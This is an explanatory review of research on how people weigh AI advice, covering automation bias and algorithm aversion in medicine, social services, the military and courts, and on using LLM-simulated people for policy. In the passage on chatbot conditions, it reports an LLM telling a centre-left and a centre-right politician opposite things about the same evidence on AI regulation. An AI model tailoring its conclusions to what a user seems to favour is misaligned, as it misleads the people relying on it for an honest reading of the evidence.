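Counting how often people agree with an AI system is not enough, because agreeing is right when the advice is right. Researchers therefore look at cases where the person and the system disagree at first, and calculate two rates:

- The share of wrong advice accepted. Of the cases where the person was right and the system was wrong, in how many did the person give up the right answer?
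- The share of right advice rejected. Of the cases where the person was wrong and the system was right, in how many did the person fail to take the advice?

People can err by accepting an AI system's advice when it is wrong or by rejecting it when it is right. Ideally, the rates of both errors would be zero. Someone who always follows the advice accepts all the wrong advice and rejects none of the right advice, while someone who never follows it does the reverse.

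When the answer is a number, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose an official expects 40 applications for a grant, an AI system predicts 60, and she settles on 55. She has moved 15 of the 20 applications towards the prediction, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.75. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it. The measure is undefined if the advice matches her first estimate.

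Is 0.75 too much? That depends on how accurate she and the system are. If their errors are unrelated and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the weight that gives the smallest expected squared error is

w = σₚ² / (σₚ² + σₐ²)

where σₚ is the typical size of the person's errors (their standard deviation) and σₐ is the typical size of the system's. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If her errors are typically twice as large as the system's, it is 4/5, or 0.8, and 0.75 is slightly too little.

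Errors are often related, for example because she and the system both rely on last year's figures. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the best weight becomes

w = (σₚ² − ρσₚσₐ) / (σₚ² + σₐ² − 2ρσₚσₐ)

If her errors are twice as large as the system's and the correlation is 0.5, this comes to 1. She should then drop her own estimate, because it adds nothing to the system's. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists overlook this overlap and treat their own information and the AI's predictions as independent. They also gave the predictions too little weight, and on average the predictions did not improve their performance.

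### Aversion, appreciation and selective adherence

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a medical example, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

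In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, for tasks such as predicting how well business students would do. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. In one experiment, participants guessed someone's weight from a photograph and then saw another estimate. On average, they moved their guess 45% of the way toward that estimate if they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 30% if they thought other people had. But national security professionals gave algorithms less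 weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked people in the Netherlands to make decisions about teachers' contracts. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. Members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. The pattern did not appear among the 1,345 civil servants in the final experiment, although people often cite the paper as evidence about officials. That experiment took place shortly after a scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits, which may have made the civil servants more careful.

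Officials have also caught a real system's mistakes. Call workers at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that workers were more likely to override the system when the displayed score was wrong, even though they could not see the correct one.

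### Doctors and chatbots

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. The researchers gave half of the physicians recommendations that contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

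Physicians who received clean recommendations scored an average of 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent, according to graders who did not know which group each physician was in. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases would be about 28 points if the others were unaffected. The training clearly did not fully protect the physicians from flawed advice. But the trial had no group that worked without AI, so we cannot tell whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

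A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce the harm. In it, 72 trained physicians diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice again contained planted errors for three of the cases. Some physicians also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light that combined ratings from three different LLMs. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but other LLMs may spot a planted error more easily than one they would all make.

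*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the errors were the system's own. The system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and gives an answer with citations. Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and could change their own answers.

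Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They accepted 35 per cent of the wrong advice and rejected 36 per cent of the right advice, so they were neither obeying CORA blindly nor ignoring it. However, these averages hide a large effect of the citations:

| | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one citation seemed to support CORA |
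|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 2 of 25 (8%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Right advice rejected | 33 of 50 (66%) | 28 of 121 (23%) |

Supportive citations led physicians to give up right answers as well as to correct their mistakes. The numbers for wrong advice are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether a citation was supportive. Those already half convinced by CORA may have read its sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

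These counts also imply that CORA was right about 87.5 per cent of the time, so the physicians would have scored about five points higher by accepting all its advice. They rejected right advice 61 times and accepted wrong advice 17 times, so in this experiment under-reliance led to more wrong answers than over-reliance did. Similarly, *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two other trials in which physicians who worked with an AI system did not clearly outperform the system alone.

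### Caseworkers and food stamps

Applicants for American food stamps often ask charity caseworkers for help with the complicated rules. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 such caseworkers in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. Thirty-one worked alone, and the other 94 saw suggestions that looked like a chatbot's. The researchers had decided in advance which suggestions would be right and which would be wrong.

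| Accuracy of the suggestions | Average accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even the poor suggestions helped on average, because the caseworkers did not know many of the answers. On hard questions, a correct suggestion raised accuracy from 22 to 68 per cent. But on easy questions, which at least three-quarters of caseworkers answered correctly without help, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds.

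Caseworkers' accuracy improved little once the chatbot's suggestions were more than about 80 per cent accurate. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65 per cent of the hard questions right. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust.

A better explanation may be that the caseworkers couldn't tell good suggestions from bad. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). More trust would have raised their scores with a good chatbot, but lowered them on the easy questions that a bad one got wrong. However, the caseworkers had been asked not to look anything up, and at work they can check the manual.

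### Soldiers, teachers and a judge

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. A human analyst or an AI system then usually gave them advice, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer. The study compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

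The cadets changed their answer after 14 per cent of recommendations and the civilians after 23 per cent. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, possibly because of their training. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent right in the practice rounds, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Changing answers less often is also an improvement only if the rejected advice is wrong.

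Serving soldiers seem to be more wary of AI when lives are at stake. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real AI military targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if many civilians might die (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). More detailed information removed the difference.

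Shereshevsky says there was no sign of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. One limitation is that a decision to strike has no correct answer to check against, so the experiments show which source soldiers trusted more, but not whether they trusted either too much.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. They told some experts that a person had given the score and others that an AI system had. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22 per cent further from the objective rating if they thought the score came from AI. When the score was too lenient, it made no clear difference who they thought had given it.

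In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues report an experiment in which a real judge received a risk score in randomly chosen bail cases. The scores did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the scores, or with an LLM, would have made the decisions less accurate, so a judge would have been right to give the advice little weight.

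### What might reconcile the results

The findings may differ because only some participants had seen the system fail. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' research had watched the model make mistakes, while those in Logg and colleagues' had not. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions in a row. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when a system was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If this explanation is right, people may check a system less as it improves, and its remaining errors may become harder to catch.

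Expertise can help people resist wrong advice, but it can also lead them to reject good advice. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones, and *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a strong protective effect of training, though among only 20 radiology residents. But the national security professionals also resisted good advice, and the trade magazine Medical Economics reports that algorithm aversion is strongest among highly trained experts. The benefit probably comes from having information that the system lacks, rather than from seniority. The hotline workers in Allegheny County heard the call and could look up the family's history, so they had some grounds for doubting a strange score.

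Time pressure should increase over-reliance, since checking takes time. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attribute automation bias to how people divide their attention. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. The recent trials provide little direct evidence about time pressure. Kahn and colleagues varied the time limit, but they also made the aircraft harder to see, so the two effects are difficult to separate.

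Being accountable for a decision can make people more careful. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy. This might explain why the Israeli personnel were cautious. But an organisation can also make people accountable for disagreeing with the machine. A clerk who must justify her decision in writing only when she overrides a score has a good reason to follow it.

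Prior beliefs also matter, and the usual measures can miss their effect. If an official already believes something false and a chatbot agrees with her, the case counts neither as accepting wrong advice nor as rejecting correct advice, because the two never disagree. But the chatbot's agreement may make her more confident and lead her to stop looking for evidence.

Finally, the experiments differ in whether people had to give their own answer before seeing the system's. Chanda and colleagues made physicians commit to an answer before they saw CORA's, whereas the physicians in Pakistan could read ChatGPT's diagnosis first. In simulated criminal cases, wrong advice misled people more when they saw it before making their own judgement. Each of these explanations is partial at best, because the experiments differ in too many ways at once.

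### The conditions behind a chatbot's answer

An epidemic modeller can list most of the assumptions behind a projection, but chatbot users usually can't do this for an answer because they don't know which of their words affected it.

AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* describes small tests in which the campaign group's researchers asked an LLM to answer two emails about AI regulation. Both emails asked what the evidence most strongly supported. According to the reply to Saskia Esken, a centre-left German politician, the evidence favoured strong regulation. According to the reply to Friedrich Merz, a centre-right one, it favoured caution about regulation. Both replies expressed medium confidence. The emails differed in the worries they expressed as well as the people they named, so the names alone may not explain the reversal, but the evidence about regulation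 was the same for both politicians.

In another test, the researchers changed only the stated source of an argument for nuclear power. The LLM rated the argument's strength at 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to a university economics institute, and at 0.58 when it was attributed to a foundation that normally opposes nuclear power. Many people would find the argument more convincing from an opponent. AlgorithmWatch says similar changes often made no difference, and it did not try to measure how often they do make a difference.

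Larger tests show that the form of a question and the documents supplied with it can also matter:

- Gosciak and colleagues gave a real chatbot for caseworkers 89 questions in two forms. It got 85 per cent right when it could choose from a list of answers, and 76 per cent when it had to write its own.
- Chanda and colleagues tested five LLMs on dermatology cases published after their training. With documents that CORA had retrieved, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 77.1 to 80.5 per cent, and that of Gemma 3, a weaker model, from 37.5 to 60.2 per cent. These figures cover only the 44 per cent of questions for which CORA judged that it had found enough evidence.

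The better model depended less on the documents, and newer models may depend on them even less. But neither test measured how much an answer changes when someone slightly rewords the question. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues studied a related effect and found that trivial changes in a prompt's formatting could change one small model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That figure is a poor guide to current models.

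A user rarely sees this variation, because she normally gets one fluent answer with no error range. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent language makes automation bias worse, but found no direct test of this. The phrase "medium confidence" doesn't solve the problem, since both of the contradictory replies about regulation included it. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, found that even leading models still give "confident but incorrect answers at significant rates".

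### From the laboratory to the office

Most of the experiments include far more AI errors than people would encounter at work. In both trials with planted errors, half of the recommendations were wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists saw only the errors an AI system made on its own. The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, about 2 per cent. Pathologists lost accuracy by adopting a wrong prediction in 12 observations, or 0.2 per cent of the total.

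The last figure, 0.2 per cent, is reassuring about that system, but it is low mainly because the system was rarely wrong. About one wrong prediction in ten was followed by harm. A hospital with a less accurate system could not expect the same rate, and it could not estimate its own by taking a tenth of its system's error rate, because people's vigilance may change with the number of errors they see. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) similarly argues that how far judges follow a tool is not a fixed trait and depends partly on the design of the experiment.

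The tasks are also artificial. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on diagnostic LLMs comes from written cases or other structured tasks. In a real consultation, a doctor can ask another question or order a test, and she may have 20 more patients waiting.

One trial with real patients found little sign of over-reliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by physicians who did not. A statistical classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, which is good evidence that the physicians were not copying the chatbot's text. It is weaker evidence about their judgement, because they might have ignored good advice, and the trial did not include planted errors to test whether they would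 notice.

Organisations can catch mistakes that an individual misses, for example through a second reader or an appeal. They can also make a modest individual tendency to defer much more serious by giving everyone the same system, because everyone then receives the same errors.

People who distrust an AI system can still act on its advice often. Shereshevsky gives the example of a traditional process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or over 18,000 a year. Officers who rejected nine out of ten of the system's targets would look very averse to algorithms in an experiment, yet they would approve about 1,800 strikes a year, 18 times the number of targets the traditional process identifies.

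## Can simulated people stand in for evidence about real ones?

Institutions can use AI systems to simulate people as well as to get advice. In an LLM agent simulation, language models play the people whose behaviour someone wants to study. For example, an official who wants to know how tenants would react to a new rent subsidy can have a model answer as 1,000 different tenants and read the results the same afternoon. This is appealing because a real survey takes weeks, and some experiments can't be run on real people, such as sending a bomb threat to a full stadium to see how the crowd leaves.

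The statement "61 per cent of tenants would apply" looks the same whether the tenants are real or simulated. If they are simulated, it describes what a model wrote when asked to answer as a tenant.

### How to build a simulated crowd

Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, describe a simulation of a university's graduation ceremony with about 13,000 agents, or simulated people. It has most of the parts that Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, found in their review of such systems:

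1. Personas. The builder writes a description of each agent, often using survey data so that the mix resembles the real population. The stadium has students, relatives and volunteer coordinators, some of whom cannot walk fast.
2. Prompts. The program sends the LLM an agent's persona and situation, and asks what the agent does next.
3. Memory. The program stores each agent's experiences as text, then picks out those that seem recent, important or relevant and adds them to the next prompt.
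4. Interaction rules. These determine who can talk to whom and in what order the agents act. In the stadium, families share a group chat and everyone hears the official announcements.
5. Environment. Ordinary code works out what is physically possible. GPT-4.1 decides that a student wants to find her parents, and the code walks her there around the other people.
6. Aggregation. The program adds up the agents' actions, for example into the share of the crowd that has left after each minute.

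A simulated survey needs only the personas, the prompts and the adding up.

### What the result depends on

Every step of a simulation can affect the result, which can change with the wording of the personas, the memories the program happens to retrieve, and the randomness in an LLM's output. Rewording a prompt can change one answer, as the previous section described, and in a simulation it can affect thousands of agents at once.

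A simulation's results also depend on the version of the model. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, describe research in which Llama 2 was unusually forgiving in a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal, while its successor, Llama 3, was much more exploitative. They also cite a 2024 study by James Bisbee and colleagues, in which the same survey prompt produced different distributions of answers at different times. Once a company withdraws a model, nobody can check its simulations by rerunning them.

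A newer model does not necessarily imitate people better. After a model has learned from text, companies train it further, partly to make it helpful and inoffensive. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that, in tests on a collection of psychological experiments, this extra training made models systematically less like people. Taillandier and colleagues warn that agreeable agents may reach a polite consensus where real people would keep arguing.

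### Do simulated people answer like real ones?

A digital twin is an agent that imitates one particular person. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins from long interviews and had them answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The twins scored 0.83, where 1 means they matched people's answers as closely as people matched their own when asked again. Twins built only from demographic details scored 0.74, so most of that accuracy was possible without the interview. The interview-based twins scored 0.66 on economic games, in which people make choices about money.

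These scores can be high even when a model fails to tell people apart. Suppose everyone rates their family between 8 and 10 out of 10, and filling in tax forms between 1 and 3. A model that answers 9 and 2 for everybody is close to right about each person, but its answers don't show who enjoys tax forms more than their neighbour does. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) therefore takes one question at a time and measures how closely the variation in the twins' answers matches the variation in the real people's answers. The correlation was modest, about as strong as the one between height and intelligence, but higher than the 0.145 for simpler personas.

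Simulated populations also tend to have too little variety. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies from 2023 to 2025, 14 of which compared their results with some evidence about real people. All 14 checked averages, but only nine checked how much the answers varied, and seven of those found less variety than among people. For example, when GPT-4 played a game in which each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess, it favoured the same popular numbers as people but rarely chose the numbers in between.

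A simulation can get the average person right and still mispredict the group if its simulated people vary too little. In a 1978 example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, 100 people are in a square, and each will riot once enough others have started. One needs nobody else, the next needs one other rioter, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. A simulation that gave everyone the average threshold of 49.5 would have the correct mean but predict no riot, because nobody would start.

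Taillandier and colleagues report that simulations preserve more of the variety among urban, educated Westerners, about whom there is a lot of English text online, than among rural or non-Western groups. Telling the model to try harder to play a role can produce a caricature. These problems matter for governments, which may be most tempted to simulate the people they find hardest to survey.

### Realistic answers can give the wrong effect

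An official usually cares less about what people think today than about what a policy or message would change. The effect of a message is the average answer of people who saw it minus the average answer of people who didn't. Here are two invented simulations of support for a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Without the message | With the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 50 | 53 | +3 |
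| Simulation A | 60 | 63 | +3 |
| Simulation B | 51.5 | 51.5 | 0 |

Simulation A is wrong by 10 points in both columns, but the errors cancel, so its estimate of the effect is exactly right. Simulation B is wrong by only 1.5 points in each column but shows no effect. Anyone who chose between them by comparing their answers with a survey would choose B.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, showed that this happens in practice, using an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries had seen one of 11 climate messages or none. Three LLMs simulated each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and environmental action. The simulated answers differed from the real ones by 24 to 26 points out of 100, hardly worse than two simple regressions, which were off by 23 to 24. But the LLMs' estimates of the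 messages' effects were off by about 9 points on average, twice the regressions' error. These estimates were barely more accurate in countries where the simulated answers were more realistic (a correlation of 0.10).

Choosing prompts by realism could make the estimated effects of messages less accurate. Showing the models examples of similar respondents produced the most realistic answers in all three, but worsened the estimated effects in eight of nine comparisons. Claude's average error for the effect on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Having the models reason from a psychological theory about values and norms improved the estimates in eight of nine comparisons. Before a policy exists, researchers usually have only the answers of people who saw no message. Judging by those answers, they would have picked the method that made the estimates worse.

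The models did worst on action. Belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with action among the real participants (0.11), but the correlation in GPT's simulated data was 0.39. The simulations seem to overstate how closely people's actions match their stated concerns.

Li and Ji used small, cheap models that were dated by 2026, and the regressions had the advantage of learning from real answers. Simulations have done better elsewhere. In 2024, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between the effects estimated from GPT-4's simulated respondents and the real effects in 70 American survey experiments. But a high correlation only means that the model ranks the effects well. Li and Ji note that simulations often get the direction and ranking right while exaggerating the size, and an official deciding whether a message is worth £2 million needs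 to know how large its effect will be.

### Asking for a forecast instead

A model can also forecast an effect directly, without simulating participants. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave LLMs the published plans of economics experiments and asked them to predict the results. She used only experiments whose results came out after the models' training data ended, so the models could not simply reproduce results from that data.

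Half of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect, which is less than one point on a test where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Guessing the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082 standard deviations. The model's forecasts were worse where it gave wider ranges, so the ranges were a reasonable guide to when it was likely to be wrong.

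This is the best evidence so far that LLMs can usefully forecast the effects of policies, but it does not support using simulated crowds. Astra's result covers 21 papers, almost all of them randomised trials with detailed plans, and longer plans led to better forecasts. A minister's half-page idea would be harder to forecast. Still, someone who wants to know how much a training scheme would raise wages should probably ask a strong model for a forecast and a range before building 1,000 simulated workers, though none of these studies compared the two methods directly.

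### Using real people to correct the simulation

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and Sun, 2026) recommends that researchers who need a reliable estimate, and not just ideas, collect some human data and use it to correct the simulation. This can provide a statistical guarantee if certain assumptions hold, whereas adjusting the prompt until the simulation looks right does not.

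For the rent subsidy, suppose 61 per cent of 10,000 simulated tenants would apply. The official also surveys 500 randomly chosen real tenants and simulates the same 500. In the simulation 60 per cent would apply, but only 48 per cent of the real tenants say they would. The simulation is 12 points too high, so the official subtracts 12 from 61 to get a corrected estimate of 49 per cent.

How much does the official gain from the simulated tenants? With as many of them as she likes and the best possible weighting, n real people become as informative as

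n / (1 − r²)

real people, where r is the correlation between simulated and real answers from person to person. If r is 0.7, the 500 tenants are worth 980. If it is 0.2, they are worth 521, and she might as well have phoned another 21 people. Since the correlations for digital twins are modest, the savings may be small for now.

### Policies that happen only once

The correction needs data from real people in the situation the official is asking about. She can survey tenants, and might try the subsidy in one town first, but a country that changes its pension age cannot observe what would have happened if it hadn't. Predicting the effect of that change is what the opening section called a climate-like task, with no record of past forecasts to check.

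A researcher can observe a real person with or without a treatment, but never both. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) presents simulation as a way around this problem, since a researcher can run a simulated person under both conditions. However, this measures the treatment's effect on the simulated person and doesn't supply the missing observation of the real one.

Even after a policy takes effect, researchers often need another model to estimate what it changed. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) tests how well LLMs forecast the effects of five policy changes at Weibo Annotations, a Chinese system in which users check each other's posts. To measure each effect, it uses a statistical model to estimate how much activity there would have been without the policy, and counts any difference of up to 20 per cent as no change. This method is sensible, but a perfect score would mean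 that the LLM agreed with another model's estimates, which depend on a level of activity nobody could observe. The 40 questions also cover the same five policy changes, so they amount to far fewer than 40 independent tests.

### What emergency planners did with a simulation

Li and colleagues spent 16 months working with the five officials who handle emergencies at a university. The first simulation had 100 agents that spread rumours online during a lockdown. The officials cared about rumours but did not trust the simulation, because much of the real talk happens in private channels and they had nothing to compare the simulation with. The researchers switched to simulating the graduation ceremony, an annual event that anyone can watch.

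The officials noticed what was missing and asked about wheelchair users, narrow aisles and the volunteers who direct the crowd, none of which they had thought to list beforehand. By late April 2025 the simulation had 3,000 agents in the actual stadium layout. It showed people colliding well before they reached distant exits, and the officials used recordings of it to train volunteers for the ceremony in May.

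The researchers attended that ceremony and found that more than half of the crowd were relatives and friends. The worst congestion formed where students went to look for them. The earlier simulations had included no relatives, so the recordings that the officials used to train their volunteers left out most of the crowd. The volunteers may well have learned something useful anyway, but nobody measured this.

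The researchers added the families, which brought the total to about 13,000 agents. The officials agreed that the simulated crowd now left much as the real one did, in about 20 minutes, and were willing to use the simulation for storms and bomb threats. In the simulation, opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time needed to evacuate 80 per cent of the crowd by 23 per cent, while moving the volunteers made little difference. The officials sent the exit proposal for a feasibility review. They also adopted separate procedures for different emergencies and new guidance for volunteers on directing distant groups as well as nearby ones.

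Li and colleagues think the simulation was useful because the officials could check it against something they knew, correct it when it looked wrong, and apply it to decisions within their own authority. The officials could do less with the bomb threat results because the police take over during a bomb threat.

Li and colleagues call the move from routine cases to emergencies a "trust bootstrap". It explains why the officials trusted the simulation but does little to justify that trust, because how people behave when leaving for lunch with their parents is weak evidence of how they would behave if they thought there was a bomb. The researchers acknowledge that they never observed a real emergency or tested whether the new procedures make anyone safer.

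It's also unclear how much the language model contributed. An exit next to the most crowded part of a stadium would probably also help in an older kind of simulation, where agents follow simple rules. Li and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. As a test, Taillandier and colleagues propose replacing the LLM agents with simple ones that make the same choices equally often but don't talk to each other. If the crowd behaves the same way, the conversations didn't affect the result.

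### Simulating opinions about AI policy

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, used simulated opinions to compare policies against three harms from AI, including political manipulation. They began with short stories about each harm and a list of measures that members of the public had suggested. An LLM rewrote each story as if some of the measures were in force, and a model then rated how severe and widespread the harm seemed. A search program tried many combinations, since the 31 measures against manipulation alone can be combined in over two billion ways.

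The model's ratings correlated with those of real people at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for how widespread the harm was, and 0.62 for how plausible the story was. These correlations come from only 18 stories, so the true figure for plausibility could easily be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.85.

The recommended policy depended heavily on the weight the researchers gave each goal. When only harm reduction counted, the program selected 11 measures on average, including some that experts considered unworkable. When harm reduction, cost and public support counted equally, it selected one or two.

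A bigger limitation is that an LLM imagines how well the policy works, and the model then rates a story in which it has worked that well. If labels on AI-generated posts do nothing to stop manipulation in reality, they can still succeed in the story. Barnett and colleagues say clearly that they measure perceived, not actual, harm reduction, and they offer the results as a starting point for discussion. The results seem suitable for that, as long as nobody later cites the ratings as measurements of the policies' effects.

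### Synthetic audiences for sale

Companies now sell simulated customers and voters, often called synthetic audiences. Aaru may be the best known. *The Wall Street Journal* called it a billion-dollar startup founded by teenagers in a 2026 headline. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) complain in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that many of these products use secret methods, are designed for quick marketing questions, and give little idea of how uncertain their answers are.

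A company's valuation reflects what investors expect to earn and is very little evidence that its simulated voters vote like real ones. Independent evidence is also scarce. *Synthetic Personalities* notes that published research had lacked digital twins built from the mix of customer and survey records that market research firms hold. A buyer can test the simulations by asking the seller to predict the results of several finished but unpublished experiments, including the treatment effects as well as the average responses.

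### When a provisional result becomes the baseline

Luo and colleagues worry that after a government uses a simulation, the result can gain authority by entering the official record, even if everyone agrees at first that it is provisional. Later decisions refer to it, and people eventually adjust new models to agree with it.

Suppose a city simulates recent immigrants, concludes that 20 per cent of them would use a new advice service, and hires only enough staff to serve that many. The next year, 20 per cent use the service because there is no room for anyone else, and the city's analysts adjust their new model to match. The original guess now appears to have two years of evidence behind it.

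To prevent this and other harms, Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions:

- Do not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. Such simulations should have no major role in policy unless their builders have tested them against what the community itself reports, calibrated them with its participation, and disclosed which differences within the group they cannot capture.
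- Do not simulate people without their participation. They should help to choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, and be able to contest the interpretation before it affects policy.
- Do not simulate without accountability. The record should name who made each important choice, someone other than the commissioning party should control the validation, and people affected should have a way to challenge the result.

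They also want developers to publish and update a report on each simulation. The report would cover who built the simulation, whom they consulted, how they validated it, who should interpret the results, and how its use has turned out.

Luo and colleagues make this argument in a short workshop paper. They don't document a case of an LLM simulation becoming a baseline or measure how often it happens, and they expect governments to adopt the technology slowly. The mechanism is plausible, since central banks built on the retracted climate paper in much the same way, but so far it is a prediction about institutions.

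Meeting the preconditions would also be expensive. Much of the appeal of simulated people is that nobody has to recruit real ones, and a city that had already gathered enough immigrants to design and test the model could ask them about the advice service directly. Luo and colleagues may prefer that. For the stadium, full participation seems excessive, though it would have been easy to ask a few parents where they planned to meet their children. Luo and colleagues use a similar event to illustrate both the promise and the danger of simulation, because planners could use it to find where a crowd will get stuck, and so could an attacker.

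### Exploring and predicting

Defenders of these simulations can accept most of the criticism and still want to use them. Wu and colleagues cite Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that LLM simulations are a promising research method if researchers can manage problems such as bias and lack of diversity. Staff can use a simulation to try dozens of options with few resources, rehearse an emergency, and find problems that nobody had considered. One of the university's officials complained that everyone in the crowd was a "blank human" in their usual exercises, which were held around a table with a map.

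A simulation can help find blind spots even if it is often wrong. If it shows people getting stuck on a staircase, an official can go and look, and she loses ten minutes if it was a false alarm. But if the simulation shows no congestion there, that is no reason to skip the visit.

Taillandier and colleagues think the standard of evidence should depend on the use. They accept LLM agents in games and training, where a plausible conversation is enough. For exploring ideas, they want the main pattern to hold when the random numbers, prompt wording and model change. For explaining why something happens, they would allow LLMs only as parts of a larger model with explicit rules. They think no current method supports precise predictions of elections or policy effects. Vivalt's results suggest that this last view is too strict for predicting the average effect in an ordinary trial, but it seems right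 for crowds and markets, where people respond to each other and a small error can spread.

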